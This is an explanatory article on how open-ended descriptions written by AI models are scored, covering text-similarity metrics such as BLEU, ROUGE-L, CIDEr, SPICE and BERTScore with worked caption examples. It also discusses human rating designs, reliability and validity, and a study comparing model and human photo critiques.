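# Evaluating open-ended model descriptions with text-similarity scores and human ratings

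## Two ways of scoring an open-ended description

AI models can describe many things in ordinary sentences, including photographs, videos, tables of data, and what a single neuron inside another model responds to. Many different free-form *descriptions* of the same thing can be right. Researchers score descriptions in two main ways. A program can measure how closely a description matches an existing text about the same input, or people can read it and rate it for qualities such as accuracy and coverage. Many papers report both scores, and different models often score higher on each.

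### One picture, three captions

For a study of how captioning models have changed since 2017, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, used a film still of a nurse vaccinating a boy. A human description of it has the boy, who "laughs and yelps with pain as he is given a vaccine", and a chuckling nurse. Here are three invented captions for the same still:

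- A child is getting an injection.
- A nurse vaccinates a boy, who laughs and cries out at the same moment, and the nurse finds it funny too.
- A boy laughs as the chuckling nurse listens to his heart with a stethoscope.

The first two captions are accurate, but only the second is detailed. The third reads well but gets the event wrong. It still shares "a boy laughs" and "the chuckling nurse" with the human description, while the first shares almost no wording with it. Real systems also produce sparse captions. A 2017 model described this still as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", which mentions two people but no event.

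The third caption can't be the best if accuracy matters at all. The choice between the other two depends on what the caption is for. Somebody who cannot see the film wants the second, and somebody sorting ten thousand stills into folders may prefer the first. Murlidaran and Eckstein partly defined "best" when they told the newer models in their study to write one sentence and leave out objects that do not help a reader understand the scene. The picture also doesn't determine how to weigh one virtue against another. A long description with nine correct details and one invented object may be better or worse than a short one with two correct details.

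An answer key works only when a question has been narrowed to one answer. In *AesCanvas*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a test with two parts. One part has 301 multiple-choice cases that ask whether an image suits a stated use, such as an exhibition or an advertisement. The researchers kept only cases with a single supportable answer, and they score responses by counting correct choices. The other part asks for a written critique of an image, where they concede that "no single reference exhausts the valid analyses of an image". Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, explain that dialogue researchers call this difficulty the "one-to-many" problem because one input can have many plausible responses.

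Having an expert write the answer key does not help much, since a second expert would write a different one. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, start from the observation that competent critiques of the same photograph routinely disagree. Murlidaran and Eckstein collected 20 human descriptions of each image and had 50 other people vote on them, showing each voter five of the 20 at a time along with two decoys from other images. The description with the most votes became the "gold standard" for that image. The vote finds a description that many people like, but it does not make the other 19 wrong. Even several references together miss some of what is in a picture and many of the ways to word it, as *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) illustrates with captions of everyday photographs.

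### How the usual study runs

The critique experiment in *AesCanvas* is typical enough to serve as a template, and describing it involves most of the field's vocabulary.

A *system* is a model, or a model with a particular prompt and settings, so one model told to write 50 words and then 150 counts as two systems. Hu and colleagues gave every system the same 6,000 requests, spread evenly over photographs, paintings and virtual imagery such as game scenes. An *item* is one of the resulting descriptions together with the input it describes, such as the stethoscope caption and the film still.

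Next, a program compares each description with a *reference*, a text about the same input used as the standard, such as the human sentence about the yelping boy. The program outputs a *similarity score*. Hu and colleagues computed five of these. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore and a sentence-embedding score compare numerical representations of meaning. (They added a sixth score that compares the critique with the image itself.) All five rest on the assumption that a text closer to the reference is better. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, identifies and disputes this assumption.

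References usually come from people, but in *AesCanvas* models wrote them, another model screened them, and five people checked a sample of 1,000. Ghiasvand and colleagues took theirs from an online photography forum. They used the three highest-ranked comments on each photo and scored a model's critique by its best match among the three.

People then rate only a sample, because reading is slow. Hu and colleagues drew 100 cases at random and took the critiques that five systems had written for each. Two raters, or *annotators*, separately rated all 500 critiques, which is called a *crossed design*. Neither saw which system had written a critique or how the other had rated it. They judged each critique on four *criteria*, each a single quality with its own definition and scale. "Visual grounding", for instance, was whether visible evidence in the image supports the claims in the text. A critique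 got one point or none on each criterion, and its final score was one plus the number of points, so scores ran from 1 to 5.

That scale measures a critique's strength relative to the other critiques of the same image, so a critique that scores 1 may still be decent. More often, annotators score each criterion on its own five-point scale. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) does this for long image captions, with three criteria: descriptiveness (how thoroughly the caption covers the image), relevance (whether its objects, attributes and relationships are right) and fluency. Separate scores should show differences between the three vaccination captions that a single overall score would hide. The sparse one should score well on relevance and poorly on descriptiveness, and the stethoscope one should score well on fluency and poorly on relevance.

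Many studies now add an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to rate texts in place of a person. Hu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5. They gave it the image and the anonymous critiques in random order, but not the reference.

Finally, everything is averaged into tables with one figure per system for each kind of score. If $H_{ij}$ is the score that annotator $j$ gave to item $i$, and a system has $N$ rated items, its human score in *AesCanvas* is

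$$\text{HumanScore} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{2} H_{ij}.$$

With $N = 100$, one number in the table is the average of 200 scores, or 800 yes-or-no judgements. The similarity figure beside it, for the same system, is an average over all 6,000 requests.

The scale of the human part is typical. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 conference papers in which people evaluated longer machine-written texts. The papers that gave the figures had a median of three annotators and 170 rated samples. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) is at the larger end. It evaluates generated images, but the same procedure can be used for descriptions. It collected three independent ratings for each of 900 images on four criteria, presented the images in random order and hid the model names. Automatic scores are more common than human ratings. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues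 (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 95 per cent used automatic scores. In 2025, some 43 per cent used human evaluation and 46 per cent used an LLM judge.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Suppose two annotators rate four captions for coverage. One gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. They give every caption a different rating from each other, but they put the captions in the same order with the same gaps between them.

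*Agreement* is how far annotators give the same ratings to the same items, and here exact agreement is zero. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between items rather than error. Here it may be high if the second annotator's steady leniency is not counted as error. (Steady leniency or harshness is called a *rater effect*.) *Normative Data of Dutch Idiomatic Expressions*, a study of how people judge idioms, gives the example of two teachers whose essay grades differ but rise and fall together. If both annotators instead give every caption a 4, they agree perfectly, but their ratings are useless for telling the captions apart. Researchers regularly use the two words interchangeably. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* criticises this because the choice between agreement and reliability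 determines which statistic to compute.

The definition of reliability comes from the theory of educational testing, which Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, apply to machine-written text. An observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$, which nobody can see, and an error $E$ that varies around zero and has nothing to do with $T$. Reliability is then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)},$$

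where Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the bottom line is the variance of the observed score $X$. If the observed ratings of a set of captions have a variance of 1.0, and real differences between the captions account for 0.7 of it, reliability is 0.7. The other 0.3 is noise, such as a caption misread late in the afternoon. Xiao and colleagues apply the ratio to differences between whole systems, but it works in the same way for single items.

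Noise of this kind shrinks as ratings accumulate because the errors cancel, but systematic error remains. It threatens *validity*, which is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a language exam whose marking scheme rewards specialist knowledge of some subject, so fluent speakers without that knowledge always score too low. Similarly, annotators asked to rate the accuracy of descriptions might reward confident, detailed prose. They would then all give the stethoscope caption a good mark. Their agreement would be excellent, but the average would be wrong, and hiring ten more annotators with the same habit would make it more stable without correcting it.

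Unlike word count, accuracy and usefulness have no obvious measure, so evaluators have to define them and then argue that a given score tracks the definition. For this reason, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in the social sciences, and they recommend using social scientists' tools for questioning validity.

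### Correlation, item by item and system by system

Researchers usually check whether a similarity score tracks human ratings by computing a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. The coefficient is +1 when the scores, plotted against the ratings, lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is little or no linear relationship. The scales do not need to match, so a score from 0 to 1 can correlate perfectly with ratings from 1 to 5. Some versions of the coefficient, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, use only the order of the figures.

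The answer depends heavily on what the lists contain. In this made-up example, three systems each describe three images. Each cell shows the human rating, then the similarity score.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 / 0.30 | 3 / 0.10 | 2 / 0.20 | 2 / 0.20 |
| System B | 4 / 0.20 | 2 / 0.40 | 3 / 0.30 | 3 / 0.30 |
| System C | 4 / 0.40 | 3 / 0.50 | 5 / 0.30 | 4 / 0.40 |

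An *item-level* score belongs to one item, such as system B's 4 on the first image. A *system-level* score is a system's average, such as B's 3 in the last column. The correlation is +1 across the three averages but exactly 0 across the nine single items. On the second image, B's description has a higher similarity score than A's, contrary to the human ratings.

Both figures are correct. The similarity score puts the systems in the right order, but it is no help in filtering out individual bad descriptions. The perfect system-level figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, since three systems will fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

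### What a results table leaves open

Suppose one system scores 0.39 and another scores 0.42, as in an example from Xiao and colleagues. A reader needs the answers to two questions before concluding anything from the difference.

A similarity score measures how close a description is to particular texts. Researchers have to check whether that closeness reflects accuracy, coverage or merely a similar length and tone. They seldom specify which quality they mean to measure, and Yang and colleagues find that automatic scores are used as broad proxies for quality. Average human ratings need the same scrutiny, because they measure whatever the annotators took the criterion to mean.

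Repeating a study with different people and items can change either kind of score. Most similarity scores are identical each time a program computes them on the same texts, which can make them look more reliable than they are, but they still depend on the choice of images and references. An average human rating also depends on the images, as well as on the raters, and the choice of raters matters a good deal when there are only two.

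## How text-similarity scores are computed

Similarity scores are usually computed without the image. None of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr, SPICE and BERTScore uses it, as Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) note in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*. Researchers still rely on these scores, some of which are more than twenty years old. In *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains*, Cardia, Angileri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI-written descriptions of charts, diagrams and other scientific images for blind readers, and found that the studies relied heavily on text overlap.

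One toy example can illustrate nearly all of these scores. A photograph shows a small black cat asleep on a red armchair, and the reference is "a black cat sleeps on a red chair". The caption "a black cat sleeps on a red sofa" is false, while "a dark kitten naps in an armchair" is acceptable, though it leaves out the chair's colour.

### Counting shared words

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed *BLEU* as a quick substitute for human judges of machine translation. It measures how close a translation is to a professional reference translation by comparing their *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The basic quantity is precision, the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

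Plain precision can give a high score to an output that only repeats a word from the reference. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" would get 7 out of 7 for single words. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, so that an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the output gets 2 out of 7.

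The sofa caption has eight words, and seven of them match. So do 6 of its 7 two-word runs, 5 of its 6 three-word runs and 4 of its 5 four-word runs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four precisions, $p_1$ to $p_4$, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

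Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. For the sofa caption both are 8, so the penalty is 1 and BLEU is $(\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac45)^{1/4} = 0.5^{1/4} \approx 0.84$. The penalty lowers the scores of fragments such as "a black cat", which have perfect precision because everything in them matches the reference. This fragment has three words and the reference has eight, so its penalty is $e^{1-8/3}$, or about 0.19.

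The kitten caption shares only the word "a" with the reference and no two-word run, so $p_2$ is zero and the geometric mean is too. Papineni and colleagues expected such zeros to be extremely rare, because they meant BLEU for whole test sets. BLEU is computed by adding up the matches over all of a system's outputs before dividing, so one sentence with no matches does not make the total score zero. If a single system had written both cat captions, its BLEU would be 0.44, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.42. Researchers who score sentences one at a time often use a smoothed version that avoids the zeros.

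ROUGE-L comes from research on summaries. It uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words, the description $m$ and the reference $n$, then precision is $L/m$ and recall, the share of the reference that the description recovers, is $L/n$. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

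The sofa caption and the reference share "a black cat sleeps on a red", so $L=7$ and F1 is $14/16 = 0.875$. The kitten caption shares only "a" with the reference, so its F1 is $2/(7+8) = 0.133$. The false caption scores more than six times as high as the acceptable one. Some versions of ROUGE-L give recall more weight than precision, but that would not help here. The sofa caption's score would stay at 0.875 because its precision and recall are equal, and the kitten caption's score could only move between 0.125 and 0.143.

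Word order affects the two scores differently. "On a red chair a black cat sleeps" has the same words and meaning as the reference, but their longest common subsequence is four words, so ROUGE-L drops to 0.5. BLEU drops less, to 0.69, because most of the short runs of words still match.

Scores that count matching words commonly miss similarities in meaning. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives two captions that people wrote for the same photograph and that have no words in common: "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". METEOR, another score from translation research, partly addresses this problem by also matching word stems, synonyms and paraphrases from a stored list.

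### Scores designed for captions

BLEU and ROUGE-L give a match on "a" as much credit as a match on "cat", although "a" conveys almost no information about a picture. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) gives rare words more weight. It is meant to measure how close a caption comes to the way most people describe the image, which the paper distinguishes from how much people like the caption.

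A program first reduces words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish". It then gives each n-gram $k$ in a text the weight

$$g_k = \frac{h_k}{\sum_l h_l}\,\log\frac{|I|}{d_k},$$

where $h_k$ is how often the n-gram occurs in that text, $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset, and $d_k$ is the number of images with at least one reference that contains it. An n-gram found in the references of every image has weight zero, because $\log 1 = 0$. In a dataset of 1,000 images, the logarithm is about 4.6 for a word that occurs for ten of them.

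The weights for each text form a long list of numbers, or *vector*, and the program compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It averages this cosine over the references and then over n-gram lengths from one to four. For single words, suppose "a" and "on" have weight zero and all other words weigh the same. The sofa caption and the reference then each have five words that count, four of which match, so the cosine is 0.8. If "chair" and "sofa" are rarer and weigh twice as much as the others, the cosine falls to 0.5. The kitten caption gets zero because the only word it shares with the reference has no weight.

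CIDEr computes its weights from the whole dataset, so the same caption and reference can get a different score in a different dataset. For example, the word "cat" would count for little in a collection of cat photographs.

Most caption benchmarks use a variant, CIDEr-D, which Vedantam and colleagues designed to be harder to game. It drops the stemming, so wrong word forms no longer match, and clips the counts of repeated n-grams much as BLEU does. It also multiplies each comparison by $e^{-\Delta^2/72}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between caption and reference. Against a ten-word reference, a caption of 16 words keeps 61 per cent of its score and one of 30 words keeps 0.4 per cent. This makes CIDEr-D close to useless for scoring a paragraph-long description against single-sentence references. Finally, CIDEr-D multiplies the result by 10 to bring its values closer to those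 of other scores.

SPICE compares scene graphs instead of n-grams. A parser turns each caption into a *scene graph*, a set of objects with their attributes and the relations between them, and the score is an F1 over the matching statements. Parsed by hand, the cat reference gives six statements: there is a cat, there is a chair, the cat is black, the cat is asleep, the chair is red, and the cat is on the chair. The sofa caption also gives six, but only the three about the cat alone match. Precision and recall are both 3/6, so SPICE is 0.5. One wrong noun keeps three statements from matching because SPICE gives no partial credit. Anderson and colleagues reasoned that relations such as "on" are too common to deserve credit when attached to the wrong objects.

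The false caption loses much more here than under ROUGE-L, but the kitten caption scores zero. Statements match only if their words are the same apart from inflection, or if the dictionary database WordNet lists them as synonyms. A kitten is a kind of cat and an armchair is a kind of chair, so neither pair counts as synonyms.

The SPICE score can be split by type of statement. Counting only statements about colour, for instance, measures how well a system identifies colours. But the score depends on the parser, and *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) shows a caption that the parser misreads, which can make the score wrong. SPICE also ignores fluency, so a garbled caption that named the right things could still score well.

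### Comparing meanings as vectors

A language model can convert a text into a vector, called an *embedding*. Texts with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The simplest embedding score is the cosine between one vector for the whole description and one for the whole reference. Ghiasvand and colleagues used this score in their photo-critique study, with a model (all-mpnet-base-v2) that averages the vectors of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words). Because a single vector represents the whole text, the score mostly reflects whether the two texts are about the same subject.

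Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the tokens separate. A model such as BERT gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it. The program then computes the cosine between every token in the reference and every token in the description. These invented figures show the procedure for the reference "cat sleeps" and the description "dark kitten naps":

| | dark | kitten | naps |
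|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| sleeps | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

For recall, each reference token takes its highest value, and the average is $(0.8+0.7)/2=0.75$. For precision, each token of the description does the same, which gives $(0.3+0.8+0.7)/3=0.60$. F1 is 0.67. In general, with reference tokens $x_i$, description tokens $y_j$, and all vectors scaled to length one,

$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max_j x_i\cdot y_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j\max_i x_i\cdot y_j,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

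Zhang and colleagues call this *greedy* matching. Each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text, regardless of the other matches. Several tokens can match the same one, so there is no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. The averages can optionally give rarer tokens more weight, as CIDEr does.

Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues computed the average score $b$ of a million pairs of random sentences and replaced each score $s$ with $(s-b)/(1-b)$. If $b$ were 0.85, raw scores of 0.90 and 0.95 would become 0.33 and 0.67. The ranking stays the same, but a score of zero now means that two texts are about as similar as two random sentences, and scores can be negative.

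Embeddings help most with paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues report that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". With embeddings, the kitten caption should score much higher, since "kitten" is close to "cat" and "naps" to "sleeps".

Seven of the sofa caption's eight words match the reference, in the same positions, and a sofa is closely related to a chair. If "sofa" and "chair" had a cosine of 0.8 and the other seven pairs were close to 1, the caption's BERTScore before rescaling would be about 0.975. The kitten caption has a different word at almost every position, which makes it unlikely to score that high. So the false sofa caption probably still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. These scores measure how related two texts are, so a false caption can score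 high if it is closely related to the true one.

### Scores trained on human ratings

Another approach is to train a model to predict human ratings. *BLEURT* (2020) starts from BERT with its ordinary training, then trains it on millions of sentence pairs made by damaging sentences from Wikipedia, and finally on people's ratings of translations. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, list the kinds of damage as deleting words, blanking words out for a model to fill in, and translating a sentence into another language and back.

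Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT puts both texts through the model together and gets one vector $v$ for the pair. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) gives the rest as a formula. The predicted rating is $\hat y = Wv+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and training minimises the average squared gap between prediction and human rating,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2.$$

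A model trained like this could in principle learn to penalize a sentence heavily for one wrong noun, which cosine similarity cannot do. But it would need training ratings that penalize such errors. BLEURT's ratings come from translation, where a good output says the same thing as the reference, whereas two good descriptions of a picture may mention different things. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that trained scores may work poorly on kinds of text absent from their training data.

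COMET is also trained on human ratings of translations and uses a multilingual encoder. In its standard form, it converts the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors, then feeds the vectors and the differences between them to a small network that predicts the rating. A photograph has no source sentence, so anyone who applies COMET to captions has to supply other text in its place. Sarto and colleagues describe Polos, a score better suited to captions because it takes the image along with the texts and is trained on human judgements of captions.

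### Several references and the human baseline

Many datasets have more than one reference for each input. The COCO collection of photographs has five captions per image, and 40 for each of 5,000 test images. Suppose the cat photograph has a second reference, "a kitten naps in an armchair". The ROUGE-L scores are then:

| Caption | First reference | Second reference | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
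| "a black cat sleeps on a red sofa" | 0.875 | 0.143 | 0.509 | 0.875 |
| "a dark kitten naps in an armchair" | 0.133 | 0.923 | 0.528 | 0.923 |

The acceptable caption now scores higher on both the average and the maximum, though only slightly higher on the average. The average favours captions that resemble what most people wrote, so an unusual but correct caption scores low. With the maximum, a caption needs to match only one person's description to score well. Adding references can never lower the maximum, so the sofa caption keeps its 0.875 however many people write "chair".

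When a caption has several references, ROUGE-L and METEOR use the highest score against any single reference, and CIDEr uses the average. BLEU counts an n-gram if it occurs in any reference, up to the maximum number of times it occurs in a single reference, and its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the caption. SPICE merges the scene graphs of all the references into one, so each additional reference adds statements that the caption can match or miss.

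The same text can get a different score when the number of references changes. Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translator at 0.2571 with two references and 0.3468 with four. To test how many references are enough, Vedantam and colleagues scored descriptions of 50 images against up to 100 references each. They measured how often the scores agreed with human judges about which of two captions was closer to the references. For a single-word version of ROUGE, agreement rose from 0.63 with one reference to 0.77 with five, and kept rising until about 50 references, far more than most datasets have.

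A study may also collect several outputs from each system. Ghiasvand and colleagues collected three critiques of every photograph from each model, scored each one against the human critique it matched best out of three, and averaged the scores. This method, called *max-mapping*, lets all three model critiques match the same human one. When the researchers instead required each critique to match a different human one, the BERTScore of one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, fell by 59 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for human critiques scored the same way. The model's score fell further because its three critiques were near-copies of each other.

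Their human scores come from a *leave-one-out* procedure. Each human text in turn plays the part of the description, and the remaining ones serve as its references. With three human texts $r_1,r_2,r_3$ and a similarity score $s$, the baseline is

$$B=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\max_{j\neq i}s(r_i,r_j).$$

If the first human text has a similarity of 0.6 to the second and 0.3 to the third, and the second and third have a similarity of 0.4, the three texts' best matches are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and their mean, $B$, is 0.53. Comparing a system's score of 0.5 on such material with $B$ shows that its output is about as close to the human texts as they are to one another.

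A system can score above the human baseline $B$ without writing better than people or even like them. Suppose that any two of the three human texts have an embedding cosine of 0.5, so that $B$ is 0.5. A vector pointing in the average direction of all three has a cosine of $2/\sqrt6\approx0.82$ with each. A text that mentions a little of everything may come close to that direction, although no person would write it. All nine models in the photo-critique study beat the human baseline on embedding cosine.

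The baseline also depends on how many human texts there are, since a larger pool makes a close match more likely. For 400 photographs with at least six comments, Ghiasvand and colleagues found that the cosine baseline rose from 0.451 with two critiques per photograph to 0.509 with three and 0.562 with six. Leaving one out also means that each human text is compared with one fewer reference than each model text. The researchers corrected for this by scoring each model critique against two human critiques at a time and averaging over the possible pairs.

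### What the numbers mean, and what changes them

| Score | Range | Meaning of a value |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 to 1 | Typical share of the description's one- to four-word runs found in the references, less the brevity penalty |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0 to 1 | Share of words common to both texts in the same order |
| CIDEr | 0 to 1 (CIDEr-D: 0 to 10) | Overlap in n-grams, with more weight for rare ones |
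| SPICE | 0 to 1 | Overlap in objects, attributes and relations |
| Embedding cosine | −1 to 1 | How nearly two text vectors point the same way |
| BERTScore | −1 to 1; if rescaled, 1 for identical texts and about 0 for random pairs | Average closeness of best-matching tokens |
| BLEURT, COMET | Depends on the trained model | Predicted human rating, on a scale inherited from the training data |

Scores from different metrics can't be compared directly. When Ghiasvand and colleagues' human critiques are compared with one another, the same texts have a baseline of 0.147 on ROUGE-L, 0.514 on embedding cosine, 0.114 on rescaled BERTScore and −1.077 on BLEURT. The cosine doesn't show that the critiques are half alike, and the negative BLEURT score doesn't mean that they are bad. BLEURT was trained on translations that should have the same meaning, and critiques by different people usually don't.

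Differences between scores are just as hard to compare across metrics. In the example above, rescaling turned a 0.05 gap between two raw BERTScores into a 0.33 gap, although the texts did not change. So a gain of 0.05 on one metric is not necessarily a larger improvement than a gain of 0.02 on another.

Scores with the same name can differ because of their settings. "ROUGE" alone may refer to precision, recall or F1, and to matches of single words, word pairs or the longest common subsequence. *Tokenisation*, the way a program cuts text into units, also affects the score. If it splits "armchair" into "arm" and "chair", the kitten caption gains a second match and its ROUGE-L rises from 0.133 to 0.25. Eigler and colleagues found a much worse problem: the default ROUGE tokeniser discards Cyrillic letters, so the score fails on Ukrainian text.

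For embedding and trained scores, the main setting is the *checkpoint*, the particular saved version of the model. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve models for BERTScore and chose different ones for English and Chinese. They chose which of the model's internal layers to take the vectors from by testing the layers on a set of translations. Two BERTScores are comparable only if they were computed with the same model, layer, token weighting, rescaling and references.

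## Why similarity scores depart from human judgement

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested whether AI models critique photographs the way people do, and many of their findings concern the similarity scores. They used 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback. Each post had a photograph, a title and short text by the photographer, and three critiques by other members. Nine models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5, received the photograph and the photographer's text and wrote three critiques of 50 to 150 words.

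| Score | Nine models | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 to 0.147 | 0.147 |
| BERTScore (rescaled) | 0.055 to 0.103 | 0.114 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.594 to 0.649 | 0.514 |
| BLEURT | −0.932 to −0.601 | −1.077 |

The models outscore the human baseline on cosine similarity and BLEURT, but none of the nine beats it on ROUGE-L or BERTScore. Researchers who reported only one of these scores could conclude from the same critiques that the models match people or that they fall short, depending on which score they chose.

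As a check, two annotators read 150 pairs, each with one model critique and one human critique of the same photograph, and rated how similar the two were in substance, ignoring length and style. On a scale from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), the average rating was 2.59, between "mostly different" and "half similar". The annotators gave the same rating to 31.8 per cent of the pairs and came within one point of each other on 73.6 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.43, too low for the ratings to settle small differences between models.

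The pairs covered three of the nine models, with 50 pairs each. The annotators rated the critiques by the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, closest to the human ones (2.81, against 2.52 for InternVL3-8B and 2.43 for Qwen2-VL-7B). Qwen3.5-397B also ranks first on cosine similarity. But Qwen2-VL-7B ranks first on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and Qwen3.5-397B ranks last on BLEURT by a wide margin. Three models are very few, but the result is a reason not to assume that the strictest score is closest to human judgement.

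Several things can separate a similarity score from a human rating, and a researcher needs a different test for each.

### Correct details that the references leave out

One photographer in the study asked whether a moody picture of a trailer at night was too dark. Two commenters said yes and one said no. If only one of those comments is used as the reference, a sensible critique might look wrong simply because it disagrees with that comment.

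Comparing a detailed description with a reference can penalise correct details that the reference omits, even when nobody disputes them. *Describe Anything* (2025) reports this problem with a benchmark that checked a video-captioning model for hallucinations, meaning invented details, by comparing its captions with reference captions. The model often gave correct details about a person's gestures and expression that the reference did not mention, and the benchmark counted them as hallucinations. A model can therefore raise its score on such a benchmark by writing less.

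A similarity score can depart from human judgement because of the references it uses. Researchers can test for this by keeping the descriptions fixed and changing the references. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to merge the five human captions of each photograph in a standard collection into one fuller caption. They then trained one captioning model on the merged captions and another on the five separate ones. Five people ranked captions from four models for 50 images. The model trained on merged captions came first, with an average rank of 1.87, while the one trained on separate captions averaged 2.64. ROUGE-L reversed that order when the outputs were scored against the original captions, giving the merged-caption model 0.321 and the separate-caption model 0.372. When the same outputs were scored against the merged captions, the two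 models got 0.391 and 0.353 respectively, which matches the order in the human ranking.

Missing details are probably not the whole explanation. The merged references are also longer and come from the same procedure as the winning model's training data, so length and style may account for part of the change. A low score can also reflect poor captions rather than poor references. An untrained version of the model wrote long captions that scored only 0.106 on ROUGE-L against the originals, and people ranked those last too.

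*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checks captions more directly, without reference texts. It uses 25,650 multiple-choice questions about 346 images. A language model tries to answer them from the caption alone and can choose "uncertain". A wrong answer suggests that the caption contains an error, while "uncertain" suggests that it left something out. A similarity score combines these two faults into one number. But *CapProbe*'s results depend on which model reads the captions, and AI models wrote the questions.

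### Length

The human critiques average 54 words. The models average between 101 and 151 words when asked for 50 to 150, and several hundred when given no limit. ROUGE-L cannot be high when two texts differ so much in length. Against a 54-word reference, a 380-word critique that contained every word of the reference in order would have an F1 of only $108/434$, or 0.25.

Here is what happened to one model, Gemma-4-31B, as Ghiasvand and colleagues asked for shorter critiques:

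| Requested length | Average words | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 380.5 | 0.101 | −0.073 | 0.646 |
| 50–150 words | 121.5 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.648 |
| 30–60 words | 49.4 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.631 |
| 20–45 words | 37.1 | 0.163 | 0.175 | 0.618 |
| Human critiques | 54.0 | 0.147 | 0.114 | 0.514 |

The rise in ROUGE-L from 0.101 to 0.163 is not purely an effect of length, because the prompt without a limit also lacked the instruction to write as an experienced photographer. The other three prompts differ only in the word range. Across those three, Gemma's ROUGE-L still rises from 0.147 to 0.163 and its BERTScore from 0.103 to 0.175, and both scores go from at or below the human baseline to above it. Six of the seven models that received the shorter limits passed the human baseline on BERTScore. The seventh, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, wrote about 100 words or more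 despite the limits.

A shorter critique also differs in content, and it might really be closer to what people write, since Gemma may drop its weaker remarks first when space is tight. A cleaner experiment cuts existing texts and changes nothing else. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 comments from two political forums to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. They then computed the average cosine between comments at each length. With embeddings from the language model DeBERTa, the average rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a model trained specifically to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

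Ghiasvand and colleagues computed cosine similarity with mpnet, which may be why the cosine scores in the table hardly change with length. A study using BGE might find a large effect. However, Liu and Shu changed the length of both texts in a pair together, whereas references normally stay the same length, so the figures from their experiment do not apply directly.

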